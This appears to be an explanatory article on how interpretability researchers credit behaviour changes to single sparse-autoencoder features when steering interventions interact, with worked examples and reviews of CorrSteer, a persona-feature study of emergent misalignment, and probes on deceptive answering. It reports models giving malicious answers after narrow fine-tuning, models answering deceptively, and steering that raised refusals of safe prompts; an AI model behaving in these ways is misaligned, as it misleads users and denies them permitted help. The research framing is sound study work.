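# Crediting a change in model behaviour to single features when interventions interact

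## What it means to say that a feature drove a gain

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. In much of the work on large language models, they change something inside the model while it runs, measure what happens to the output, and name the internal part responsible. Often that part is a single "feature", roughly a pattern of internal activity that goes with some recognisable concept. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, amplified one feature out of 32,768 in a small reasoning model, and its accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, amplified one feature in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta,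 and its accuracy on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K rose from 46.7% to 88.8%.

To say that the feature drove the gain is to compare two runs, one with the feature amplified and one without, while everything else in the model stays as it happened to be. The 42-point gain on GSM8K came with a prompt that asked for the answer directly. When the prompt already told the model to reason step by step, He and colleagues found that the same amplification moved accuracy from 96.1% to 96.5%. How much a feature adds depends on what is already in place. Here the step-by-step prompt had left little room to improve, and other features can have the same effect.

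### Activations, features and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of thousands of numbers for every token, called the activation and written h. Each layer computes something from h and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes it as the channel through which the model's components communicate.

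The individual numbers in h are hard to interpret, because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and packs them in as nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo the packing. It learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is feature i's decoder direction, which is fixed; zᵢ is zero or positive and measures how active the feature is on this token; and b is a constant. On any given token, zᵢ is zero for nearly all features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) documents the SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. Their dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million directions, and Google trained them aiming for between 10 and 150 active directions per token.

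A feature gets its name from the texts on which it is active. The one in the Countdown experiment responds to tokens such as "Oh!" in conversation, and a language model that read the examples labelled it a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. The label describes when the feature is active, but showing what the feature does to the output requires intervening on it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. AI agents searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for the best match to each of 20 concepts. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for how selectively its chosen features responded to the concept, close to the 98.92 of features that experts had picked. The best score for how far the features pushed the model's writing towards the concept was only 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features.

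### Steering, ablation and the score

The usual intervention is steering. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation and lets the model carry on from the altered vector. With several features the edit is

h + Σ cᵢdᵢ

where the sum runs over the features being steered and cᵢ sets how hard to push on feature i. A negative cᵢ pushes the other way: at a strength of −10 in place of +10, Kim and colleagues saw Countdown accuracy fall to 23.8%. Studies differ in where and when they push. The Countdown experiment added the direction at every token the model generated, whereas He and colleagues steered only at the first. They also made their change to the feature's activation inside the SAE, though what then reaches the model is still some multiple of the feature's direction, so the formula covers both cases.

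Ablation instead removes a contribution that is already there. For an SAE feature, this means subtracting zᵢdᵢ from h; for larger components, such as a whole attention head, researchers overwrite the output with zero or an average value. Activation patching, a related method, replaces the component's value with the one it takes on another input. Zhang and colleagues express all of these as the output after the intervention minus the output before it, with all other causal factors held constant.

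The "output" in that formula must be a single number, the score. It can be accuracy on a test, the share of requests a model refuses, or the difference between the model's logits (its raw ratings) for two candidate next words. A steering score also needs a baseline, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. Tan and colleagues have a judge model rate how strongly the steered text expresses the concept, then subtract the rating of the unsteered text or of text steered along a random direction of equal length, whichever is higher.

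One function can express all this. Let S be the set of features that are on in a run, and let v(S) be the gain in score over a run with none of them on, so that v(none) = 0. The list of which features are on and which are off is the run's mask. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) uses the same construction for ablation. It takes the 16 most active features on a prompt, keeps the contributions of those in S, deletes the rest and leaves everything else in the activation unchanged. "On" means "added" in steering and "left in place" in ablation, where the unaltered model is the run with all 16 features on. The arithmetic that follows is the same for both.

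### Three features, eight runs

Suppose a researcher has three features, A, B and C, each with a fixed steering strength, and runs the model under all eight masks. The numbers are invented and, unlike real ones, have no sampling noise. The gains in accuracy, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Features on | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
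| Gain v(S) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 15 |

Together the features are worth 15 points. How much of that is due to each?

A feature's contribution to a gain can be measured by its solo effect or its removal effect. The solo effect is the gain from switching on that feature by itself, which for feature A is v(A) − v(none). The removal effect is the drop from switching it off when all three features are on, which for A is v(ABC) − v(BC).

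| Feature | Solo effect | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 − 0 = 6 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| B | 6 − 0 = 6 | 15 − 11 = 4 |
| C | 0 − 0 = 0 | 15 − 7 = 8 |
| Sum | 12 | 21 |

The two methods rank B and C in opposite order. Someone who steered the features one at a time would conclude that A and B each drive the gain and that C is inert, while someone who started with the full set and ablated features would find C twice as important as B. Both would have measured correctly. The solo effects sum to 12 points and the removal effects to 21, so neither column adds up to the 15-point gain.

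The two measurements differ in their background, meaning which other features are on while one is tested. Solo effects are measured with all the others off and removal effects with all the others on, and there are backgrounds in between. Switching on A adds 6 points when nothing else is on, 1 point when only B is on, 11 when only C is on and 9 when both are. A third reading of "A's contribution" is therefore an average over backgrounds. The main effect of a factorial experiment gives every background equal weight, while the Shapley value, from game theory, averages over the orders in which the features could be added.

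Explanation methods for other kinds of model face the same choice. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts 26 of them by how they remove an input, what model behaviour they record and how they summarise the results as one number per input, and treats these three decisions as independent. Choosing steering as the intervention and accuracy as the score therefore doesn't determine whether to report the solo effect, the removal effect or the average. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call these three readings pure, full and partial effects, and show that the choice between them can change even the sign of an effect. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and measured the effect of including or leaving out each word. The word "but" made the rating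 more negative on its own and more positive when combined with the other words, as one would expect of a word that introduces a contrast with "bad".

### Interactions between two features

What separates the readings is interaction. For A and B it is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The interaction between features A and B is the gain from turning both on minus the sum of their separate effects. It also equals the amount by which A's effect changes when B is already on, or B's when A is, because each calculation combines the same four scores: neither feature on, only A on, only B on, and both on.

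The interaction between A and B is 7 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −5, because each adds 6 points alone but the pair adds only 7. A negative interaction between two helpful features indicates that they are redundant. They have much the same effect, perhaps because either one is enough to make the model check its working, so adding the second helps little. Redundant features need not point in similar directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three features in a Qwen model whose directions are close to perpendicular (the most similar pair has a cosine of 0.24, where 1 would mean identical). The model still wrote fluent and coherent text with any one of them suppressed, but with all three suppressed it produced grammatical sentences with no content.

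The interaction between A and C is 11 − 6 − 0 + 0 = +5, which indicates mutual support, or synergy. C has no effect alone but raises A's gain from 6 to 11. For example, C might make the model's working longer, which would help only once A has got the model to show its working. The interaction between B and C is 6 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 0, so their joint gain is the sum of their solo effects.

Logic gates show both patterns in their extreme form. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers two components that feed a third. If the third needs both inputs (an AND gate), restoring either input alone in a broken run leaves the output broken, while breaking either one in a working run destroys the output. If a working output scores 1 and a broken one scores 0, each input has a solo effect of 0 and a removal effect of 1, and the interaction between them is +1. If one input is enough (an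 OR gate), the solo effects are 1, the removal effects are 0 and the interaction is −1. An experimenter who ran only one kind of test would miss both inputs in one of the two circuits.

The interaction between two features can depend on the background, meaning which other features are on. Ma and colleagues use a notation for this interaction that always includes the background. The −5 for A and B was calculated with C off. With C on, the same calculation gives v(ABC) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(C) = 15 − 11 − 6 + 0 = −2, so A and B are less redundant when C is on. The change from −5 to −2 is a three-feature interaction of +3, which belongs to A, B and C jointly rather than to any pair.

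With that term included, the effects add up to the full gain of 15. The solo effects sum to 12, the pairwise interactions sum to −5 + 5 + 0 = 0, and the three-feature interaction adds 3. The same terms give the removal effects, because taking a feature out of the full set removes its solo effect and every interaction it was part of. For C that is 0 + 5 + 0 + 3 = 8, and for B it is 6 − 5 + 0 + 3 = 4. The second column adds up to more than the full gain because each removal effect includes the whole three-feature term, so the column counts it three times, while the solo effects omit it.

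### When the readings agree

If there are no interactions of any order, the effects are additive. Each feature i has a fixed effect aᵢ, and v(S) is the sum of aᵢ over the features in S. Switching on feature i adds aᵢ whatever else is on, so its solo effect, its removal effect and any average over backgrounds, however weighted, all equal aᵢ. Had A, B and C been additive with the same solo effects, all three together would have gained 12 points, and removing each one alone from the full set would have lowered the gain by 6, 6 and 0 points respectively. "Feature A contributed 6 points" would then have one meaning, and a single pair of runs would establish it.

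A steering edit is a sum in the activation, but the score is measured at the model's output, so the effects of the edit's parts on the score need not add. Ma and colleagues prove that the effects are additive if the score is an affine function of the edited activation, that is, a constant plus a weighted sum of its entries. The remaining layers of a language model are not guaranteed to compute such a function.

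Without additivity, the readings can differ, though not necessarily for every feature. If the three-feature term in the example were 0 instead of 3, the full set would gain 12 points, and A's solo effect and removal effect would both be 6. They would match only because A's interactions with B (−5) and C (+5) happen to cancel. A would still add 1 point next to B and 11 next to C. A researcher who measured the solo and removal effects and found them equal could easily conclude, wrongly, that A's effect was independent of B and C.

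A report that one feature drove a gain usually rests on tests against one background, meaning one setting of the other features, and often nobody has tested the feature against other backgrounds. When features interact, which further runs does a researcher need, and what can the researcher conclude from them about each feature's contribution?

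## How steering studies credit single features today

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) steered one feature and then sets of features on the same models and benchmarks, so their results allow a comparison between the two that a report on a single feature leaves out. They used the open-weight models Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, with published SAEs for the layers of each.

### From correlation to a steered set

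CorrSteer begins by searching for features that go with success. The model answers up to 4,000 questions from a benchmark. For each feature, the researchers record its highest activation zᵢ while the model is writing the answer, and whether the answer was correct (y). They then rank the features by the correlation between the two:

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) · Var(y))

The steering strength cᵢ is the feature's mean activation on the questions in the same data that the model got right. Steering adds cᵢdᵢ for each chosen feature at that feature's layer, from the last token of the prompt through the answer.

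CorrSteer has three versions. CorrSteer-S steers the single feature with the highest correlation across all layers. CorrSteer-A steers the top feature from every layer except the first, or 25 features on Gemma-2 2B. CorrSteer-P starts with the same features, steers each one alone on a small validation set, and keeps those that improve performance over the unsteered model.

The table gives percentage scores for Gemma-2 2B on four of the eight benchmarks, with the standard deviation over five random seeds (three for GSM8K). MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. BBQ tests for social bias, here with questions that the accompanying text does not answer. The HarmBench score is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

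| Benchmark | Unsteered | S (one feature) | A (one per layer) | P (pruned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 ± 0.04 | 52.99 ± 0.47 | 55.48 ± 0.59 | 54.70 ± 1.22 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.46 ± 0.21 | 62.39 ± 0.02 | 62.06 ± 0.84 | 66.00 ± 2.15 |
| HarmBench | 46.61 ± 2.78 | 46.61 ± 0.76 | 73.75 ± 8.84 | 66.08 ± 20.20 |
| GSM8K | 54.44 ± 0.35 | 53.63 ± 0.72 | 40.34 ± 24.43 | 53.10 ± 0.74 |

On HarmBench, steering with the single best feature did not change the refusal rate, while steering with the set of 25, which includes that feature, raised it by 27 points. Results for Llama-3.1 8B were similar. It refused 0.71% of the requests unsteered, 0.36% with one feature and 17.86% with one feature per layer. A researcher who had run only CorrSteer-S, the single-feature method, would have concluded that the feature had no effect on refusal.

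Cho and colleagues interpret the advantage of A over S as a sign that features collaborate across layers, but the same scores could also arise with no interaction at all. If each of the other 24 features raised refusals by 1.1 points on its own, the effects would sum to 27 points. An effect of 1.1 points would be hard to see in any single-feature test, since the unsteered model's score varied by more than that between seeds. Telling the two explanations apart would require precise measurements of the solo effects of all 25 features, but Cho and colleagues report only which features passed the pruning test.

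The choice of the "best" feature was also close to arbitrary. In Cho and colleagues' HarmBench list, the top features of the 25 layers all have correlations between 0.69 and 0.78. The highest correlation belongs to a feature in layer 7 whose label mentions the rejection of arguments in court cases. A feature for semicolons reaches 0.69, and one for food and culinary experiences reaches 0.75.

On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 14 points under A, but the standard deviation over three seeds was 24 points, which is what one collapsed run and two ordinary ones would produce. A set that works with one sample of training questions can evidently fail badly with another.

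The strength of the steering also matters. In a sweep with one seed, Cho and colleagues multiplied all the strengths by a common factor. At the normal setting, the model refused 60% of harmful requests from HarmBench, up from 46%, but it also refused 22% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, up from 2%. So part of the gain on HarmBench was a greater readiness to refuse in general. At double strength the model broke down, and its refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5%.

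### What the pruning step tests

CorrSteer-P keeps feature i if the model scores higher with only that feature steered than with none, that is, if v(i) > 0. This tests the feature's effect on its own and does not measure its effect when the other 24 are also steered, which is how CorrSteer-A uses it.

Cho and colleagues write that a feature that correlates with success but fails the test either has no causal role or "interact[s] negatively with other features", and that pruning filters such features out. Because the test steers only one feature at a time, pruning can detect a negative interaction with what the model is already doing, but not one with another steered feature. For the same reason, it will discard a feature like C in the three-feature example, which does nothing alone but adds 5 points once A is on.

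If effects were additive and the validation scores exact, every discarded feature would have a solo effect of zero or less, so the pruned set would score at least as well as the full one. This held on BBQ, where pruning kept 7 of the 25 features and the score on ambiguous questions rose by 4 points. But the pruned set scored almost 8 points lower than the full set on HarmBench, and slightly lower on MMLU. Some of the discarded features may have improved the score when combined with others.

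Noise could explain the drop equally well. Cho and colleagues split the HarmBench prompts into 108 for ranking features, about 12 for pruning and 280 for the final test. With 12 prompts, a feature passes only if the model refuses at least one more of them than before, a jump of about 8 points. A feature that raises the refusal rate by one or two points would usually fail. The GSM8K validation set had 50 problems, and the model scored 53.10% when steered with all the features that had passed individually, a little below its unsteered score.

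Testing 25 features one at a time takes only 25 runs besides the unsteered one. Measuring the removal effects, by removing each feature in turn from the full set as researchers often do with attention heads, would take another 25. Cho and colleagues report neither kind of run in the main text or the appendices. The appendices do include controls for the set as a whole. For example, when the researchers replaced the chosen features with random ones, MMLU accuracy fell to 6%, mostly because the model no longer answered in the required format. So the choice of features mattered, but this control does not measure how much each one contributed.

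The closest thing to a removal test removed a group of features rather than a single one. To check whether the MMLU gain came only from tidier formatting, Cho and colleagues dropped the 11 features whose labels referred to punctuation, code and the like, and steered the remaining 14. Accuracy was 55.12%, against 55.48% for all 25, so the 11 formatting features had a joint removal effect of only 0.36 points. They might still have a larger effect when steered by themselves, which nobody tested. If they had gained 2 points alone, the two groups would be largely redundant, and a researcher who dropped the other 14 first could have credited the gain to formatting.

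### Several features for one concept

CorrSteer-A's features have little in common beyond their correlation with success. Features that all represent the same thing might reinforce one another more reliably. In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a model mention the bridge constantly. A later attempt to reproduce the effect with the Eiffel Tower used the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Published SAEs for that model contain at least 19 features that respond to the tower.

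The experimenter first tuned the strength of one such feature in layer 15. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the user's instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The experimenter then steered two features together, and finally eight from four layers, using an optimisation program to search for the best strengths.

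Eight features scored only slightly better than one. Answers became somewhat more fluent and followed instructions better, but the ratings for mentioning the tower slipped slightly. Higher scores were possible, since telling the model in the prompt to mention the tower scored 1.67, against 0.44 for the first version with one feature. The gain may have been small because the features are redundant, or because the score was too noisy for the optimiser to find good strengths for all eight.

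The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the strengths changed along with the set. It compares the best setting found for one feature with the best found for eight, but calculating an interaction would have required fixing each feature's strength and then switching features on and off. The result is still a useful contrast to HarmBench, because one feature achieved nearly as much as the set, while on HarmBench one feature did nothing and the set had a large effect.

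### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, attributes a safety problem called emergent misalignment mainly to one feature. The problem can arise when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice on car maintenance. The model then starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

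The OpenAI team compared GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen on 44 test prompts, and took the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and filtered out the weaker features, which left ten. The strongest responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it "toxic persona".

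The case for this feature rests on two kinds of run. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This is better evidence than a solo effect alone. All ten features had become more active during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned models provide a second background, in which the other nine are at raised levels. (Subtracting is not quite a removal, since a large enough push takes the feature below zero.)

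In the main text of their paper, Wang and colleagues steer only one feature at a time. No run adds the toxic persona feature together with a sarcasm feature, or subtracts both. Their claim that the toxic persona feature "most strongly controls" emergent misalignment is based on a ranking of ten separate effects, each measured at its own steering strength. The ranking doesn't show what share of the misalignment belongs to each feature, or whether the misalignment can be divided into shares at all.

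There are signs that the combinations would matter. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model had the same mix of bad behaviours as any one feature produced, which would be unsurprising if several features were acting together. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, and their directions are more alike than those of random features, so their effects may overlap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that understanding how these representations interact may need deeper investigation.

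*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also applies this procedure to three open-weight models, steering features up in aligned models and down in misaligned ones, with the same 10% limit on incoherent answers.

### Found by correlation, used by intervention

Even without considering combinations of features, crediting a feature depends on having found the right one. CorrSteer and the OpenAI study both selected candidate features by observing activations before intervening. A feature can predict a behaviour without helping to produce it. For example, a correct answer on HarmBench is a refusal, so any feature that activates on typical refusal wording will correlate with success.

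A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose that features A and B are always equally active, and that only B affects the output. Across ordinary prompts, A's activation predicts the output exactly as well as B's does, but adding or removing A doesn't change the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured the size of this problem in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Their tasks were simple ones, such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. For each feature, they made two predictions of how its removal would change the log-probability of the answer. One was observational: they fitted a line relating the log-probability to the feature's activation across prompts, and read the predicted change off the line. The other used the model's gradient, the rate at which the output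 F changes as the activation h changes:

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ · ∇F(h)

Here Δ is the edit that removes the feature. Guo and colleagues then removed the feature and compared the actual effect with each prediction. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the fitted line in only 17–35%. The line scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as a miss. It did so because it used the feature's activation only at the last token, and many features had been active only on earlier tokens.

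One of their examples, chosen afterwards as an illustration, is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by an observational importance score barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

CorrSteer's pruning step offers some protection because it discards candidates that fail when steered. But it can't recover an important feature that was never a candidate because its correlation was low. Guo and colleagues found that sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, for every model and task they compared.

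When features were pushed to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was wrong by more than half its size for most of them. The gradient also does not account for interactions, because the formula is linear in Δ and its prediction for two features is always the sum of its predictions for each.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch with a truth probe, a linear classifier that reads from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Only 12 of the 100 features best aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe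 and 1% for 16 random features.

Ablating more of the shared features flipped more answers, up to about 96 features. Beyond that, fewer answers flipped, because the features further down the list pushed the answer the other way and partly cancelled the effect. The total effect of ablating a large set can therefore understate the effects of some features in it.

### A label may not describe the effect

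A claim that "the refusal feature" or "the toxic persona feature" caused something also depends on the feature's label being accurate. Researchers usually check the label by steering the feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes the results of steering at a range of strengths instead.

One feature in Gemma-2-2B-it was labelled as marking disclaimers, in which the model points out that it is an AI. The researchers steered it while asking the model open questions, such as what fascinates it, and collected 36 answers at each strength. Without steering, 97% of answers contained a disclaimer. Moderate negative steering lowered this to 61%, which fits the label. But every answer was now also written as a collective "we", up from 6% without steering, and the label gave no reason to expect this. The text was as varied as normal and mostly free of repetition,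 so the change was not a sign of the model breaking down.

A feature in Qwen3-1.7B with a similar label gave a less clear result. Disclaimers appeared in 88% of answers without steering and became rarer with steering in either direction. Moderate positive steering replaced many of them with a contemplative, philosophical voice, but only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switch of this kind. It is therefore unclear how common such switches are, especially as most of Qwen's answers had already degenerated at the strengths where its style changed. The Gemma case does establish that a label can pass a test at one strength and fail to describe a large part of the feature's effect at another.

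The effect can vary with the context as well. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features one at a time in each of four models, and measured how consistently each feature moved the output across different texts and how many features in a later layer it disturbed. Some features steered much more cleanly than others, and Duan could partly predict which ones from properties such as how closely other directions in the dictionary surround the feature's own. Steering a single feature thus changes one direction at one layer, but the measured effect includes the response of every later layer, along with changes in features the researcher didn't intend to change.

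## Why the effects of joint interventions do not add up

Features add up in the activation, yet their effects on behaviour often do not, because the functions that the later layers compute are curved.

### From the activation to the score

Let F(h) be the score that results when the later layers start from activation h, and let δᵢ = cᵢdᵢ be the edit that steers feature i. Suppose that F is affine, so that F(h) = k + w·h for some constant k and weights w. Then

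F(h + δᵢ + δⱼ) − F(h) = w·δᵢ + w·δⱼ

The right-hand side is the sum of the two solo effects. The starting activation h no longer appears, so each feature's effect depends on neither the prompt nor the other feature. Ma and colleagues prove additivity for this case.

If F is curved, the gradient formula needs a further term:

F(h + δ) − F(h) ≈ ∇F(h)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, which records how the slopes of F change as the activation moves. Steering feature i alone gives a solo effect of ∇F(h)·δᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ, and likewise for feature j. Putting δ = δᵢ + δⱼ into the formula and subtracting both solo effects leaves

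interaction ≈ δᵢᵀHδⱼ = cᵢcⱼ dᵢᵀHdⱼ

The quantity dᵢᵀHdⱼ is the rate at which the slope along feature j changes as the activation moves along feature i. Each feature's own curvature is already part of its solo effect, so it does not count towards the interaction.

The formula is approximate because H changes as the activation moves. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive an exact version by averaging H over the parallelogram whose corners are the activations in the four runs (with neither edit, each edit alone, and both). They prove this for a model component and the signal that flows around it, but the same argument applies to any two edits added to the same activation. The interaction can therefore be no larger than the product of the two edits' lengths and the greatest curvature inside the parallelogram.

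Two features can interact even if neither has an effect alone. Let x and y be the distances moved along two perpendicular directions, and let the score be 2xy. Moving one unit along either direction alone leaves the score at 0, while moving one unit along both raises it to 2. More generally, *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proves that when the score has zero slope along both directions, first-order measurements of single features cannot distinguish a model with such a cross term from one without it. More precise single-feature tests would not help, so the researcher has to change both features in the same run.

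The same example shows that perpendicular directions can interact, but overlapping directions don't have to. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that steering vectors for different tones of voice overlap considerably, with a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding such vectors can cancel or exaggerate a tone, but their effects on a score fail to add only if the score is curved. If the score were affine, the effects would still add, because steering towards "concise" alone would already push the model away from "expert", and its solo effect on an expertise score would include this side effect.

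### Where the curvature comes from

Erramilli names softmax attention, normalisation and the nonlinear MLPs as parts of a transformer that make one component's effect depend on another's. (An MLP is the block in each layer that processes every token separately.)

An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights with the softmax function, and copies a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens. Suppose one feature makes the head attend to an earlier token and another changes the information stored at that token. The head multiplies the weight by the information, so the second feature has a much larger effect when the first is on.

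Normalisation divides an activation by a measure of its size before it enters the next block. If steering adds a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, the total length grows by a factor of √2, so normalisation shrinks everything else in the activation to 71% of its former size. That includes the contribution of any other steered feature. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as the strength of one steering vector grows, the model's logits come to depend only on that vector and not on the prompt. The effect of a second feature, steered at the same layer with a fixed strength, therefore tends to zero.

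Many recent models use gated MLPs, which compute two linear projections of the same activation, pass one through a smooth gating function and multiply the results. A feature that opens the gate and a feature that raises the other projection will therefore have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Older MLPs without a gate can behave similarly because their units respond weakly to small inputs and strongly to large ones, and it may take two features to produce a large input.

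The part of the model where a researcher intervenes is a poor guide to how much curvature to expect. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the curvature of individual neurons with that of the whole path from neuron to output. The whole path's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, depending on the model, and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's own.

### Four kinds of interaction

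The sign of an interaction is some evidence of how two features are related. The gains below are invented, and in the last row the score cannot rise by more than 10 points.

| Relationship | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 6 | 6 | 7 | −5 |
| Serial dependence | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Suppression | 6 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Saturation | 6 | 6 | 10 | −2 |

Redundant features do similar jobs, like the backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when other attention heads fail. In serial dependence, one feature needs the output of another. In suppression, one feature counteracts another's contribution, so it has nothing to act on when the other is off. In saturation, the features may work quite differently, but the score reaches its limit.

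Studies that remove components often report the opposite signs because they measure damage. The damage from removing both features, minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone, equals the interaction with its sign reversed. For serial dependence, removing A, removing B and removing both each cause 6 points of damage, so the extra damage is 6 − 12 = −6.

Researchers have found serial dependence and suppression in GPT-2 small, an early language model, when it completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store, and Alice gave a book to". The score is the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice". Some attention heads detect that "Alice" has occurred twice, and a later group uses this to make the model less likely to predict that name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs with one head from each group. In every pair, removing one head reduced the other's contribution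 to the score, by up to 0.5 logits, as expected under serial dependence.

Suppression produces a stronger interaction in the same model. Two heads reduce the logits of names that earlier heads have copied towards the output. Erramilli found that removing these two heads raised the score by 2.27 logits when the three main copying heads were working, but by only 0.44 when those three had also been removed. By the table's convention, the interaction is 0.44 − 2.27 = −1.83 logits.

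The sign alone is not enough to identify the relationship, since three of the four rows are negative. Suppression is recognisable because adding B to A lowers the score. Redundancy and saturation look alike in the four runs, so telling them apart takes another experiment, such as repeating the runs on harder questions where the score has more room to rise. If the shortfall persists, the features probably overlap in what they do. Saturation can also give a positive sign. If a model refuses 10% of requests and each of two features alone removes 8 points, the pair can remove at most 10, so the joint change is at least 6 points above the sum of −16.

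These relationships depend on the experiment as well as the model. The experimenter chooses how strongly to intervene, which directions to treat as features and how to express the score, and each choice can create or remove an interaction.

### Strength

The formula for the interaction contains the product cᵢcⱼ. When both strengths are low, doubling them roughly doubles the solo effects but quadruples the interaction, so weaker interventions are closer to additive. When Ma and colleagues halved the contributions they were removing from SAE activations, the share of the score's variation that single-feature effects could not explain fell in eight of nine settings. Vaidvanathan and colleagues varied only one side of the pair, by moving an attention head's output gradually towards its value on another prompt. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts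 when only one strength changes.

Larger interventions also make gradients less reliable as estimates of the effects themselves. Erramilli measured this in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, using 32 coordinates as features, one for each combination of layer and token position. Erramilli estimated each coordinate's effect from the gradient, summed the estimates to predict the result of changing several coordinates together, and compared the predictions with actual runs. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those runs that the predictions explained, averaged over nine combinations of test sequences and masks.

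| Size of intervention | Gradient alone | Gradient with one fitted gain | Effects fitted directly to runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

At the larger size, the model's response levelled off and the gradient overestimated it. Erramilli corrected this by multiplying every predicted effect by a single number, the gain. Fitting the gain on 72 masks raised R² on 32 others from 0.818 to 0.960. Fitting it on only eight masks still gave 0.948.

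A gain shrinks all effects by the same factor, so it leaves their ranking unchanged and still predicts the effect of a joint intervention by adding the scaled individual effects. Its success therefore implies that most of the gradient's error in this model came from a levelling-off that affected all coordinates similarly, and that interactions between particular coordinates were small. When such interactions are large, as with the copying and suppressing heads in GPT-2, no gain can represent them.

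The gradient errors in language models can be much larger. Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates with actual patching for 14 combinations of model and task, looking at the five components with the largest true effects. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Adding the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other, Pythia-410M on the Alice-and-Bob task, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the patch moved the activation too far for the curvature at the starting point to give a good estimate. Splitting the same patch into five steps, and recalculating the slope and curvature at each, reduced the error to 18%. The formula δᵢᵀHδⱼ has the same weakness when it uses only the curvature at the starting point.

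At still higher strengths, an effect can even change sign. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards concepts such as joy and evil. As steering strength increased, the share of answers that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, levelling off at high strengths. But the probability of an individual word related to the concept usually rose to a peak and then fell. If steering one feature has already brought a word's probability to its peak, adding a second feature with a similar direction will lower that probability, even though the second feature alone would have raised it.

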